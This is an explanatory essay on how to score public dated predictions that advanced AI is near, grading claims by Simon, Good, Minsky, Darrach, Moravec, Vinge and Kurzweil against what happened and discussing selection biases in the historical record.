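# Public predictions that advanced AI is near: their track record since the 1950s and how forecasters can be held to account

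## What counts as a dated AI prediction, and how to score one

Dated predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) are about as old as the field. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, said in a talk that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. Scientists, futurists and company heads have named dates ever since, in print, on television, and lately on podcasts and social media. Others have publicly predicted slow progress, and many of them were wrong too.

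People often argue that experts oversold AI in the past, so they are probably overselling it now. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, tested this view against the original sources and concluded that later writers had exaggerated some of the best-known examples. The view may still be right, but it depends on a count of past predictions, which requires rules about which statements to include and what would make each one true.

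### Which claims count

A short-timeline claim is a public statement that a major AI capability or effect will arrive by a stated date, or within a stated and fairly short time. The statement must address a general audience, as in a book, interview or social media post, so a memo to staff does not count. Anonymous surveys do not count either, because no individual is accountable for the result, but they are useful for comparison.

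The claim also needs a named author, who is sometimes hard to identify. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal, as Muehlhauser recounts. If a speaker disowns a quotation on seeing it in print, it counts as the journalist's claim.

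Last, a prediction must give a date or a time span. *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which draws on a database of 257 AI predictions, separates timelines from conditional scenarios (cheap, easily copied human-level AI would cause mass unemployment), plans (scan a brain and simulate it) and general statements about what AI requires. Any of these may be right or wrong, but they don't give a date by which to check them. Simon's chess prediction meets this requirement, but his claim in the same 1957 talk that machines would handle the whole range of human problems "in a visible future" does not.

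A collection of AI predictions should include predictions of slow progress on the same terms as predictions of fast progress. Otherwise it will lean toward early dates, whatever the people in it believed. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives two examples from an early collection. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. (In that test, a judge converses by text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.) The collection listed Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction and left out Kapor's. It also drew on a group of people who were apparently asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later, or never. The collectors recorded the first answer as a prediction of 70 years and ignored the other two.

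### What AGI means

Many of the boldest claims concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, but definitions vary widely. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, compares several. The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly used a threshold of at least $100 billion in profits. Researchers at Google DeepMind would require a system to match the median adult on each of ten mental faculties, while a team led by Dan Hendrycks and including Yoshua Bengio used a well-educated adult as the standard.

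The same system can pass one of these tests and fail another. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI," and added that the company need not stay that valuable. OpenAI was still losing money at the time, so it was far from AGI by the terms of the Microsoft contract.

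That September, after OpenAI unveiled its model GPT-6 Astra, Huang declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes the exchange and faults Marcus as well, for helping to write one definition of AGI and then arguing from a different, harder list of requirements.

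So the scorer has to use the definition the speaker gave when making the claim, even if the speaker later loosens that definition or a critic later tightens it. If the speaker gave none, the general definition above applies.

### From a loose statement to a verdict

To grade a claim, a grader needs to know who made it, its exact wording, the definition of the thing predicted, the due date, and the resolution criteria. Resolution criteria are the observable facts, agreed in advance, that decide whether the claim came true.

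Armstrong and Sotala offer Kurzweil's statement that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 as a prediction that needs no rewording. Its speaker and wording are clear. A prediction's due date is the last day on which it could still come true as stated. "By 2029" might mean before the year begins or before it ends, so the speaker gets the benefit of the doubt and the due date is 31 December 2029. Passing the test is harder to define. Kahn notes that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman officially passed a live Turing test competition in 2014 while lacking most human mental skills. Scoring Kurzweil's prediction therefore requires knowing how long the conversations last and who judges them. Kurzweil and Kapor wrote such terms down for their bet, which hardly any other forecasters in this history did.

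For most old claims, then, a grader has to work out the criteria from the text. Armstrong and Sotala warn that the point of doing so is "not to weaken or strengthen a reviled or favored argument". Simon's most quoted prediction, from 1960, shows how easily a grader can distort a claim. He wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". In the next sentence he listed jobs in which people would keep an economic advantage, including work on rough ground and face-to-face service. A fair version of the prediction keeps the claim about what machines could do and does not add a forecast that human work would end.

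If a prediction gives a range of dates, its due date is the latest date in the range. Armstrong and Sotala wanted a single number from each prediction for their statistics, so Armstrong took the midpoint of any range and made a judgement call on phrases like "within thirty years". That is reasonable for drawing a graph, but scoring a prediction at the midpoint would mark it wrong while it could still come true.

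Some forecasts can't be scored. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, compares precise and vague forecasts. A 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is harder to check, and Muehlhauser asks whether a program that did well on IQ tests and at nothing else would count. Even precise forecasts can be hard to score. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the people who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only those aged 15 and over. A vague forecast can still be scored if every reasonable reading of it gives the same result.

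The verdict is one of five grades, and they work for both kinds of claim:

| Verdict | "It will happen by this date" | "It will not happen by this date" |
|---|---|---|
| Met on time | It happened on or before the due date | The due date passed without it |
| Met late | It happened after the due date | Does not apply |
| Not met | The due date has passed and it still has not happened | It happened on or before the due date |
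| Cannot be scored | Reasonable readings give different answers, or the facts are missing | The same |
| Not yet due | The due date lies ahead and it has not happened | The same |

Graders will still disagree when a prediction's wording is ambiguous. In 1949 the novelist Robert Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". A reader commenting on *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) objected that graders had marked this as incorrect. Heinlein was right if space travel means a person in orbit, since Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961, but the graders have a case if it means trips that ordinary people take. It also matters who does the grading. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy lists, among the weaknesses of its own forecasting data, that the person who made a forecast has usually scored it too. A speaker's claim that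 an old prediction came true therefore needs to be checked.

A verdict alone doesn't show how far off a prediction was. The lateness ratio does, by dividing the time an event took by the time the speaker allowed for it. One of Muehlhauser's precise examples is a 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, 28 years later. The yearly average at Mauna Loa, the observatory in Hawaii, reached about 380 in 2005, after 33 years, so the verdict is "met late" and the ratio is 33/28, or about 1.2. A ratio below 1 means the event came earlier than predicted, so the measure can score sceptics too. Someone who said "fifty years" about an event that took ten scores 0.2.

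If the event still hasn't happened, the ratio of actual to predicted time has only a lower limit. A 2006 prediction that allowed ten years reached a ratio of 2 in 2026, and the ratio will keep rising until the event happens. The same delay also raises the ratio more when the predicted time was short. A six-month prediction that takes a year and a ten-year prediction that takes twenty both have a ratio of 2, so a score should also include the delay in years.

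### Scoring probabilities

Careful forecasters give a probability as well as a date, which allows a finer measure. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose Ana and Ben are asked in January whether a robot will win a certain cookery contest by December. Ana says 80%, Ben says 20%, and no robot wins. Ana scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 and Ben scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, which is a useful score to beat.

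The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters to announce something other than what they believed. Squaring the gap does this. Say that rain really has a 30% chance and the forecaster announces a probability q. The average score over many such days is

0.3 × (1 − q)² + 0.7 × q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.3)²

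and this is lowest when q is 0.3, the honest answer. (Brier added up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and Ana's 0.64 would be 1.28 on it. The one-number form is now common.)

One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events correctly given an 80% chance should still fail to happen one time in five. With many forecasts, we can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. Brier published an early example with 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time. They could tell wetter days from drier ones, but they were very overconfident.

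A bare date can't be scored this way. "AGI by 2030" might express 51% confidence or 99%. If 2030 ends without AGI, the Brier score would be 0.26 in the first case and 0.98 in the second, and a grader can't tell which to use. Words like "likely" barely help because, as Muehlhauser points out, people use them for hugely different degrees of confidence. Treating every bare date as a 100% forecast would punish speakers for certainty they may never have felt. So a bare date gets a verdict and, where possible, a lateness ratio, but no Brier score. Surveys often supply the missing probabilities. A 2016 survey of AI experts asked in how many years each milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90% chance of being feasible, which allowed Levermore (2023) to check the answers closely. Levermore judged that AI had since moved faster than the experts expected in text generation and coding, and slower in game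 playing and robotics.

Even good scores are hard to compare across different sets of questions. Anyone can look accurate by predicting that world population will stay above five billion, or look perfectly calibrated by giving each coin flip a 50% chance of heads.

### Why the surviving record is skewed

Even if every claim on the list has a fair grade, the list can still mislead, because people make, report and remember some predictions more readily than others, and because some fall due sooner. These distortions are called selection effects.

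People with startling views are more likely to publicize them. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has a more urgent reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys, which people answer whether or not they have anything exciting to say, and found that the typical date in public statements was earlier by less than a decade, though this estimate is very rough. This bias can also make public predictions later, since "never" is a startling prediction too. Expert opinion is also biased toward early dates because people who expect quick progress are more likely to join the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* puts this second bias higher, at roughly decades.

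The media then repeat the boldest part of what they hear. Huang's "we've achieved AGI" made headlines in March 2026, but later in the same interview he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building a company like Nvidia at "zero percent", a remark Kahn had to search for. Anyone who collects claims from headlines will miss the second remark.

People also remember predictions selectively, depending on their views about forecasting. Muehlhauser observes that writers list a few famous failures if they think long-range forecasting is hopeless, and a few famous successes if they think it works. Simon's "any work that a man can do" is remembered as a failure, without the sentence that followed it. The remedy is to collect predictions through a fixed search before checking how they turned out, though searchers still find what is near them. Of the 65 individual forecasts in Muehlhauser's earlier study,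 41 came from two sources: a close circle of futurists from the 1990s and a single series of interviews from 2011 and 2012.

A tally of failed predictions also leaves out those that have not yet come due. Suppose that in 2025 five people predict AGI by the end of 2026 and five predict it by 2040. If it has not come when 2026 ends, the tally will show five failures out of five and omit the other five people. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts for political and economic forecasts reaching up to 25 years ahead, but when he published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) had answers to 69 of 111 questions about AI, with the rest still open.

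A fair success rate counts only predictions whose due date has passed, even if events have already settled some of the others. A prediction that advanced AI will arrive by 2040 could come true at any time before then, but it cannot fail until 2040. The reverse is true of a prediction that it will not arrive by 2040. Counting settled predictions before they are due would therefore add only successes to the optimists' record and only failures to the sceptics'.

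## 1950s to 1970s: the founders' predictions and the magazines that printed them

The founders of AI put dates on several predictions in the field's first fifteen years, and most came true late or have not come true yet. They signed most of the texts containing these predictions, so there is little doubt about what they claimed. Other predictions come from reporters' accounts, including a much-quoted one from 1970 that its supposed speaker denied making.

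### Ten years from 1957

Herbert Simon made his chess prediction on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The speech was joint work with his colleague Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They made four predictions for the next ten years: a computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition"; a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem; a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value; and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

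Simon and Newell had little evidence for their predictions, as the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show. Simon warned the audience that examples of successful programs were "still very few". One program had learned to tell the letter A from O. Another, which the two men had written with J. C. Shaw, could prove mathematical theorems. A computer at the University of Illinois composed counterpoint, one machine played decent checkers, and several others could play basic chess.

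In 1968 the strongest chess programs were still well below master level, according to *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, an entry on Boys Who Cried AI, a website that tracks failed AI predictions. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. It never held the official title, but the prediction's exception for competition rules covers that. The verdict is "met late". The prediction took forty years to come true instead of the ten Simon and Newell allowed, which gives a lateness ratio of 4 and a delay of thirty years.

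At least one listener with the right knowledge saw this coming. *Herbert Simon*, a page on the Chess Programming Wiki, quotes someone who had read about the program behind the prediction and laughed, "because I knew too much about chess". (The same person remembered the speech as taking place in 1956, which is a warning about relying on memory for dates.)

The theorem came late too, though it is harder to say how late. Halfway through the ten years, the British mathematician I. J. Good reviewed progress in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Good wrote that programs could prove elementary theorems and sometimes found better proofs than their programmers would have. One program showed that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by treating the triangle as congruent to its own mirror image. But Good conceded that programs had not yet produced much original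 thought. An early candidate for an important new theorem is the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that a computer program solved in 1996. That would make the ratio 3.9. But people had posed the conjecture, so a strict reading of "discover" would require a later date.

The music prediction cannot be scored because Simon and Newell did not say how many critics had to agree. Simon told the audience that "a competent judge" already found the Illinois computer's music aesthetically interesting, so a lenient grader could have counted the prediction as correct almost at once, but a strict grader could still consider it unfulfilled.

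The psychology prediction was not met. Psychologists borrowed ideas from computing, but most of their theories never became programs. Conversable Economist's transcript makes the prediction look much safer than it was because it ends the sentence at "or of qualitative statements", which describes nearly any theory in psychology. In the published lecture, the sentence continues and limits these to statements about the characteristics of computer programs.

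### "Any work that a man can do"

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon's 1960 prediction was about human-level AI, because Simon then listed jobs in which people would keep a comparative advantage.

In economics, a person can have a comparative advantage in a task while being worse at it than someone else. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, because the surgeon can then spend that time on surgery. Similarly, people could keep some jobs even if machines were better at all of them, so long as machines were scarce and had more valuable things to do. Simon separated the question of what machines could do from the question of what jobs people would keep, beginning his famous sentence with "Technologically" and the next one with "Economically".

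The context therefore hardly weakens the technical claim. Its twenty-year deadline passed at the end of 1980, and it had not come true. After 66 years, machines still cannot do every kind of manual work, so the ratio of elapsed time to predicted time is 3.3 and still rising.

### Good's four dates and Minsky's generation

Good gave a date for human-level AI, or something beyond it, four times in twelve years. The first was in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which the company printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He argued that a good enough machine could design a better one, setting off an "explosion" in which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. Muehlhauser collected the later dates.

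| Year | What Good predicted | Due date | Years allowed | Lateness ratio by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | "A really useful" artificial brain in 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" | End of 1988 | 30 | At least 2.3 |
| 1962 | Machines beyond the level of Newton, and an explosive development in science, in 1978 | End of 1978 | 16 | At least 4.0 |
| 1965 | A machine far surpassing any person in all intellectual activities, "more probable than not" in the twentieth century | End of 2000 | 35 | At least 1.7 |
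| 1970 | The same machine in about 1994, give or take ten years | End of 2004 | 34 | At least 1.6 |

All four predictions get the verdict "not met". The first sets a higher bar than the phrase "really useful" may suggest, because Good thought no artificial brain would be really useful until it was close to setting off the intelligence explosion.

Good was more careful than these failed predictions suggest. The 1958 guess was conditional on the event happening within a hundred years, which Good thought more likely than not. Good qualified the 1962 guess with "For what it is worth" and added that if machine intelligence reached a limit, we might have to settle for machines that were "merely fantastically useful for information retrieval", and that translated languages and wrote rather uninspired poetry. The 1965 prediction can be given a rough Brier score. "More probable than not" means a probability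 above 50%, so the score is worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would get.

Good's best guess also moved later over time. In both 1958 and 1962 it was about 1978, but by 1970 it was 1994. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good still expected the machine within a few decades and proposed an association to deal with its dangers.

These dates were based largely on expectations about hardware. Good put the brain at about ten billion neurons (the modern figure is 86 billion) and expected electronic parts to run perhaps a million times as fast as neurons within ten years. He also argued that evolution had been "extremely wasteful and blind", whereas engineers could choose their designs intelligently. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, pointed out the gap in this kind of argument in 1963, when he wrote that even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would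 know how to connect them to simulate a brain.

Shannon went on to predict that attempts to copy the brain's wiring would produce nothing very spectacular in the next decade or two, barring a breakthrough in neurophysiology. The prediction ran until 1983 and held by only a few years, as neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

Marvin Minsky's prediction is vaguer. He wrote in a 1967 book that "within a generation" few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A generation might mean 20 to 35 years, so the latest fair due date is 2002. AI was nowhere near this in 2002, so the verdict is "not met". For anyone who agrees with Jensen Huang that AGI has now arrived, the verdict is "met late", with a ratio of about 1.7.

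Minsky had said earlier, in 1961, that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. This had not happened when he died in 2016, but the prediction cannot be scored because he said only that it "may" happen.

### The perceptron in the newspapers

In July 1958 the US Navy invited reporters to see the perceptron, an early learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had modelled loosely on networks of nerve cells. The reporters watched a $2 million computer learn to tell marks on the left from marks on the right. According to Visionary Marketing (2024), *The New York Times* then reported that the Navy had shown "the embryo" of a computer that it expected to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be aware of its own existence.

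None of the startling claims had a date, so they cannot be scored. The only dated claim was the much more mundane one that the first purpose-built perceptron would be ready in about a year and cost $100,000. Rosenblatt's laboratory demonstrated the machine in public in June 1960, almost two years after the claim. The prediction therefore counts as "met late", with a ratio of actual to predicted time of about 2.

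On 13 July the *Times* ran a second story, headlined "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. Rosenblatt was making similar claims, so the reporters were not solely to blame. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes him as saying that it would be possible to build conscious brains that "could reproduce themselves on an assembly line". That summer, in an article he wrote himself for his laboratory's magazine, *The Design of an Intelligent Automaton* (Rosenblatt, 1958), he told readers that they were "about to witness the birth" of a machine that could perceive and identify its surroundings without human training.

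A specialist could find out how little evidence there was for this. Good devoted much of the 1958 lecture to the perceptron and complained that nobody had properly reported the experimental results. The perceptron seemed able to tell shapes on the left from shapes on the right, and there was "a rumour" that it could tell squares from circles. Rosenblatt appeared to have withdrawn all his mathematical theorems about it. Good listed Rosenblatt's main contributions so far, the first being that he had chosen a good name and "obtained a lot of publicity", which had helped to bring in a $100,000 grant. Good still thought the research worth doing. But his assessment appeared in an IBM research report, which few readers of the *Times* would have seen.

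### *Life* magazine, November 1970

The most disputed prediction of the period comes from Brad Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person* (1970), a *Life* article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California. Darrach described following the robot down a corridor at about four miles an hour while it looked into one room after another. In the fourth room it found a block on a platform, pushed a ramp into place, drove up and nudged the block off.

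Darrach then quoted Minsky, who had spoken "with quiet certitude", as predicting a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years. It would be able to "grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". It would start to educate itself, reach genius level within months, and a few months later have powers beyond calculation. Darrach checked this with other researchers. Many thought the timetable somewhat wishful, and "give us 15 years" was a common reply, but according to Darrach they all agreed that such a machine would come.

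Minsky denied the quotation as soon as it appeared in print, and decades later still called it "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, also disputed the article. In Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, which Muehlhauser cites, Raphael recalled that the laboratory had been switching computer systems throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything. If so, the corridor scene that opens the article did not happen. Raphael also said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

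Some of the errors can be confirmed without relying on anyone's memory. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, Shakey, as "Shaky" throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". He wrote that, with the right equipment and instructions, the robot could travel around the moon for months without direction from Earth, drilling cores and laying planks over crevices. According to another historian, Daniel Crevier, it could barely manage straight corridors. Shakey was still impressive for its time. SRI's *Shakey the Robot* credits it with planning, finding routes and rearranging simple objects.

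It is unclear whether Minsky made the prediction. He had an obvious interest in denying it, and Muehlhauser could not find a copy of the long rebuttal he is supposed to have written. But he objected in 1970, when the prediction still had eight years to run, so he was not trying to disown a failed prediction. Three years earlier he had written "within a generation", which is much longer than eight years. However, there is no good record of what he believed in 1970. He later said that he had agreed with his fellow founder John McCarthy, who estimated the wait at four to four hundred years, but the earliest evidence of this that Muehlhauser found dates from 1981.

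The prediction therefore counts as Darrach's. It had not come true by its deadline of November 1978, and its ratio has reached 7. Darrach himself also predicted in the article that a chess program would "probably master the masters" in four or five years. If that means beating the best players in the world, it took 26 years, and the ratio is more than 5.

Minsky's denial has been repeated less often than the quotation. Boys Who Cried AI's *Marvin Minsky* lists the quotation as a failed prediction of his, citing an "Interview" in *Life*, and doesn't mention the dispute. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* quotes Minsky as adding to his 1967 prediction that "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets." The nearest line in Darrach's article is "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets," which gives no date and is among the quotations already in doubt.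 The American Heritage article also attributes to Simon a promise of machines that could do any human work "by 1985". Someone probably got that date by counting Simon's twenty years from 1965, when he reprinted his 1960 essay.

Anyone collecting predictions should therefore record the source of each one. A book or lecture by the speaker is good evidence that they made the prediction. A quotation in a magazine is weaker evidence, so the collector should also check whether the speaker denied it, and when. Later articles that quote the magazine add no further evidence.

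### How common the optimism was

Muehlhauser concluded that the hype of 1956 to 1973 was real but that people often exaggerate it in the retelling. Simon, Newell, Good and Minsky were leading figures, and all of them published signed predictions that were far too early. The *Life* quotation and American Heritage's versions support his point about exaggeration. Simon's "any work" supports it less, because the missing context changes the economic claim but not the technical prediction.

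The retellings are probably most misleading about how many researchers agreed. Most early papers on AI gave no timetable, and some prominent people were openly doubtful. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that a computer of the day, the IBM 704, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, head of research at Bell Labs, answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" McCarthy had already called Pierce's general picture almost completely false, and Pierce had replied that he was "not at all converted". In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique of the methods then in use. Muehlhauser expected it to be poor but concluded that it was largely correct.

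The best evidence is a survey that the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field said when they expected machines with adult human intelligence:

| Expected wait | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Only about a quarter of them expected human-level machines by 1992. Two years earlier, Darrach had reported that fifteen years was a common estimate among the researchers he asked, which is hard to reconcile with this result. He may have spoken mostly to enthusiasts.

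The survey did not ask how confident people were. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* counts 63 respondents instead of 67 and notes that there seems to have been no option between 20 and 50 years, so the median answer of fifty years is rough. The paper still finds the group more cautious than the few people who had made early public predictions. But nobody ran such a survey in 1960, when enthusiasm may have been higher. By 1972 researchers had seen the chess prediction fail, and some of the 42% may once have been optimists.

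### Did failed promises cause the funding cuts?

Histories of AI often describe an "AI winter" that began around 1973, when governments, tired of broken promises, cut off funding. The evidence for this is mixed, and Muehlhauser, who compared several of the histories, did not investigate funding levels himself.

Disappointing results clearly contributed to funding cuts in machine translation. In 1966 a US advisory committee reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to. According to the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, the US government then cancelled all its funding for translation. Similarly, in Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI in 1973, and the government used it as the basis for ending support for AI research at all but two universities.

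The American cuts of the 1970s may have had another cause. A law known as the Mansfield Amendment required DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to favour projects with a military purpose over basic research. That would have hurt AI laboratories even if nobody had promised anything. Nils Nilsson, who helped lead the Shakey project and later wrote a history of the field, thought the promise of useful applications kept overall funding steady. He called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". A student who visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 remembered "explosive growth".

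Historians also disagree about the decline of neural networks. In the usual account, Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that simple networks like the perceptron had severe limits, and research on neural networks lost its funding. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that this official history owes much to the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach that programs machines with explicit rules and symbols. Its supporters were competing for the same resources, and the story that neural networks had reached a dead end helped make their approach look legitimate.

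The story of broken promises is also too simple, because most of the famous deadlines had not passed by 1973. Only Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions had fallen due. The date Good predicted in 1962 was still five years away, Simon's twenty-year prediction had seven years left, and the generation Minsky allowed for his had barely started. But funders could see that progress was slow.

The need for funding may also have influenced the promises. Patrick Winston, who ran the MIT laboratory after Minsky, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

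## 1980s to 2000s: futurists put dates on human-level machines

The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about selling expert systems. To build one, an engineer interviewed a specialist and turned the specialist's knowledge into hundreds or thousands of if-then rules, which a computer applied to new cases. One expert system, XCON, checked orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation to make sure each computer would ship with the right parts. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Customers could see the value of such programs without believing that machines would ever match people, so sellers had little need to predict when that would happen. The boom faded later in the decade, partly because the rules failed on cases their writers hadn't thought of and were expensive to update.

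In 1981 Japan's government presented a ten-year plan for a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason logically, converse in ordinary language and interpret pictures. One target was a translation program with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy. The project began in 1982, so it had until the end of 1992. By then its engineers had built parallel computers that made over 100 million logical inferences a second, the low end of their target range, but not machines that could converse or translate as well as planned. Translation of roughly the target quality became available to the public in the 2010s, so the verdict on that target is "met late", with a lateness ratio of about 3.

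### Three futurists and their dates

The best-known dates for human-level machines in this period came from individual writers. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave several in *Mind Children* (1988). Kirkus Reviews quotes the opening claim, that "robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years". Moravec expected the first machines to reach "human equivalence" sooner, within forty years. According to a summary from the Social Science Research Council, human equivalence included perceiving and acting as well as reasoning, though some readers think Moravec was dating only the hardware. He also expected a general-purpose home robot within ten years.

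Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, called the arrival of superhuman intelligence "the Singularity". In *The coming technological Singularity* (1993), he expected it within thirty years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999 and *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. He predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 and that his own version of the Singularity would come in 2045.

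| Speaker and year | Prediction | Due date | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | A general-purpose robot for the home | End of 1998 | Not met |
| Moravec, 1988 | Human equivalence in machines | End of 2028 | Not yet due |
| Moravec, 1988 | Robots with human intelligence are common | End of 2038 | Not yet due |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | End of 2023 | Not met |
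| Kurzweil, 1999 | A computer passes the Turing test | End of 2029 | Not yet due, on the terms of his bet with Mitch Kapor |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity | End of 2045 | Not yet due |

A lenient grader could change two of these verdicts to "met late". Companies began offering humanoid robots to households in the mid-2020s, which would give Moravec's home robot a ratio of nearly 4. Anyone who thinks today's AI already exceeds human intelligence would give Vinge a ratio of about 1.1. In the same paper, Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 has not yet passed. His most quoted sentence is harder to grade because in it he claims only that within thirty years we will have "the technological means" to create superhuman intelligence. If such a machine appeared in 2028, people could argue about whether the means had existed in 2023.

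Magazines spread these dates well beyond the books' readers. According to History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*, Vinge's idea appeared in *Omni* in January 1993, and *Whole Earth Review* published his paper that winter, after he had presented it at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In 1999 *Scientific American* ran Moravec's *Rise of the Robots*, in which he predicted that robot brains would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. He admitted that robotics had so far "failed rather completely" to live up to earlier predictions. The next year in *Wired*, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, used Kurzweil's and Moravec's forecasts to argue that some research was too dangerous to pursue. In 2011, *Time* put Kurzweil's date of 2045 on its cover.

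### From computing power to a date

All three writers reasoned from the falling price of computing. Vinge said his date rested "largely" on the steady trend in hardware. Moravec did the most arithmetic, and his version shows how the argument works.

Moravec began with the retina, because scientists understood what it computes. A computer needed about a billion operations a second to detect edges and motion as well as the retina does, which in the 1980s meant a Cray 2, one of the fastest machines in the world. Scaling up by the number of neurons in the whole brain gave ten trillion operations a second, or ten thousand Crays, as he explains in *The Universal Robot*. He then plotted how much computing a dollar had bought in past years and extended the line until ten trillion operations a second became affordable.

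In the late 1990s Moravec thought personal computers were about a million times too weak. Closing that gap would take about twenty doublings of computing per dollar, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. That means twenty years if computing per dollar doubles every year, and thirty if it doubles every eighteen months.

Even a large error in estimating the brain's computing power changes this method's predicted date relatively little. A tenfold error shifts it by only 3.3 doublings, or three to five years. Moravec (2004) recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his own estimate rose a hundredfold. In 1974 he guessed one trillion operations a second, and the retina calculation later gave ten trillion. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead of neuron count, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 100 trillion. His date for human-level machines slipped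 from 2028 in the 1988 book to 2040 in *Robot* (1999), so the predicted wait was still about 40 years.

In 1988 Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach ten trillion operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to do the same by 2030. Both hardware predictions came true early, with lateness ratios of about 0.7 and 0.8. Virginia Tech passed the first mark by 2004 with 1,100 linked Macintosh computers that cost about $6 million. In November 2020 Microsoft released the Xbox Series X, a $499 games console whose graphics chip could do twelve trillion operations a second.

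The console was not as intelligent as a person. As Shannon had objected in 1963, people can have enough hardware without knowing how to make it work like a brain. Finding out takes an unknown amount of time and further computing. John McCarthy, Moravec's former adviser, believed that existing computers were already fast enough and that AI still needed theoretical breakthroughs or, as he joked, "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

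McCarthy was probably further from the truth. Moravec points out that AI researchers' computers had been stuck at about a million instructions a second for decades. When they reached 100 million in the mid-1990s, robots began to succeed at tasks such as driving long distances. The language models of the 2020s also depend on enormous amounts of computing. So the futurists were right that cheap hardware mattered, but they had no good way to estimate how long after the hardware the intelligence would arrive.

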